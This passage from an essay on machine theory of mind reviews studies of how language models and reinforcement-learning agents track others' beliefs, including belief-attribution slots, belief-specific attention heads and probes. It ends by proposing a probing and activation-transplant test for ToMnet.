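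In these stories, the text states Anna's belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Other stories require the model to infer a belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model. When they added a sentence about what someone saw to a story that already stated the belief, the answer stayed the same in at least 95% of cases.

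Stated and inferred beliefs also shared much of the same slot. In the models without instruction training, a slot found using one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. A proponent of belief attribution can point out that one internal state receives values from two sources, as an intervening variable should. GPT-4o-mini's answers are consistent with this. After the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time if the character saw someone repaint the object, and the stated colour 84% of the time if the character missed the repainting.

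But a model that applied the rule "give the colour used by the painter Carol saw" would produce the same changes in the painting stories. Steele and colleagues changed the text to show that the inference depends on what it says about sight, but they haven't located where the network makes that inference.

General tracking explains the slot and router at least as well. The slot holds facts as readily as beliefs, and each basic story has only one believer, so the router could select "the belief sentence" without representing whose belief it is. Steele and colleagues also report in a companion paper that models use the same arrangement for fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. The router may therefore separate any described situation from the actual one. A router trained with the word "believes" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it detects more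 than that one word.

Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states meets philosophers' criteria for a belief. Their stories follow a few templates, the answers are single words, and none of the questions are about what a character will do. One of their checks failed on the Qwen models. Inserting a belief signal into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers.

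### Belief heads

In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues reported in *Mechanist* attention heads that specialise in belief. They mainly studied Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers also released versions from earlier in training. In a typical prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. The model then has to give either the final's actual location or the one James believes.

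In Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy about the stated belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy about the fact stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy about the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%. Neither change much reduced the model's general ability to predict text, and switching off random heads had little effect.

A system of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 produced this result. One agent proposed hypotheses, another ran experiments, a third checked the data and tested whether conclusions held with other methods or models, and a fourth decided what to revise. GPT-5.4 served as a separate reviewer. Human experts rated the system's work highly when it tried to reproduce 16 published papers, but those ratings don't independently confirm the finding about belief heads.

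General tracking explains the heads' behavior better than belief attribution does. The prompt includes James's belief, so the model only has to copy "Los Angeles" from the text. One group of heads may copy information from the text while another recalls facts from training, which would also explain why switching off the second group made the first task easier. Researchers could check this by replacing James's belief with a misprinted ticket and asking which city is on the ticket. The prompt doesn't include what James saw, so the result is not evidence for or against a visibility rule.

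### Agents that predict where others will go

Unlike ToMnet, language models have learned from huge amounts of text about people. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) examined networks that had not learned from such text. Three agents earned more reward when each of three landmarks had an agent close to it, so they had to spread out. The researchers trained a linear probe on one agent's network to predict where another agent would end up.

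Their first probes were misleading. One agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination without using any information from the network. The researchers therefore shuffled the agents' roles during training to remove these habits. The probes were then 50% to 70% accurate on the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. They did somewhat worse on the network's input and second hidden layer, so the first layer had made the information more explicit.

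This still may not be a representation of another agent's intention. If the agents always chose different landmarks, a probe that detected only its own agent's destination could rule out that landmark and be right about another agent half the time. The probes also did better than chance at the first step, when the starting positions may already have suggested which agent would go where. Matiisen and colleagues did not test whether changing the internal activity changed the agent's behaviour. Their agents could see one another and all the landmarks, so the task involved no false beliefs.

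*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) comes closer to the false-belief test by probing models that combine language with images or video as they process scenes from a two-dimensional gridworld. Probes could read the main character's belief from many attention heads in one of these models, LLaVA-Next-Video. Because the models also learn from language, these results can't show what a network learns from predicting moves alone.

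### A test for ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues' shuffling experiment showed that ToMnet relies on its mental embedding, but not what the embedding contains. The same tools could help to find that out. The test proposed here would use a ToMnet trained only on behaviour, because training on the agents' belief reports would itself teach the network to store beliefs.

Suppose an agent with a 5-by-5 window wants a blue object. It starts in the middle of the board, with the blue object two squares to its left and an orange one two squares to its right. It walks five squares straight up to the subgoal. On the way, the two objects swap places, at one of two moments:

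- Seen swap: the objects swap after the agent's first step, while both are in its window.
- Unseen swap: the objects swap after its fourth step, when both are out of its window.

When the agent reaches the subgoal, the board looks the same in both versions, with the blue object on the right. The agent that saw the swap should head down and to the right, and the agent that missed it should head down and to the left. Either might move down first, so researchers can best tell them apart by comparing the probabilities of left and right. They would first have to check that real agents behave this way, because in the original experiments objects swapped only when an agent reached the subgoal.

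This scene already improves on the original test. A rule that uses only distances on the current board must make the same prediction in both versions. The character embedding can also be the same in both, in which case any difference between ToMnet's predictions must come from the mental embedding.

Researchers could then train a probe to read where the agent last saw the blue object. The mental embedding has 32 values for each square $s$, which form a vector $m(s)$. A simple probe would give every square the score

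$$w \cdot m(s)$$

and choose the square with the highest score. Using the same 32 weights $w$ everywhere would make it hard for the probe to memorise particular boards. The important cases are unseen swaps, where the last-seen place differs from the true one. A control probe should try to read the true place, and another should learn from labels shuffled among episodes in which the swap happened at the same distance from the agent.

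The next step would be to transplant activity between the two versions. Transplanting the whole mental embedding would prove nothing new. The other inputs are identical, so the prediction would have to change to that of the other version. Researchers should instead transplant only the part that the probe reads. If $m'$ is the embedding from the other version and $w$ has length 1, the new embedding is

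$$m_{\text{new}}(s) = m(s) + \big[w \cdot (m'(s) - m(s))\big]\, w.$$

If this part carries the outdated location and ToMnet uses it, transplanting it from the unseen-swap run into the seen-swap run should change the prediction from right to left. The reverse transplant should change it from left to right. Transplanting a random direction should have little effect.

A harder version would take the activity from an episode in which the agent last saw the blue object at a third location. ToMnet should then predict a path to that location, even though the blue object is not there on the current board and was never there in the original episode. This would correspond to the answer "beer" in the lookback experiment. Researchers could also combine the transplant with the character embedding of an agent that wants the orange object. Changing the stored location of the blue object should then have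 little effect on the predicted path, because a belief about an object should guide only an agent that cares about it.

A failed transplant would be harder to interpret. ToMnet might predict the move from something other than the outdated location, or it might use that location in a form that this probe doesn't capture. Zhu and colleagues could read the character's belief from one direction, but intervening along it changed almost nothing, while intervening along another direction worked. Researchers should therefore also search directly for the part of the embedding that changes the prediction, as Steele and colleagues did, and test it on new boards.

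A successful transplant would show that ToMnet keeps an outdated location and predicts the agent's path from it, which a rule about current distances can't explain. But the swap the agent sees is also the nearer one, so which location ToMnet stores might still depend on distance. Repeating the transplant with the near-but-hidden and far-but-visible moves described earlier would separate the effects of distance and sight, if walls block the agents' view.
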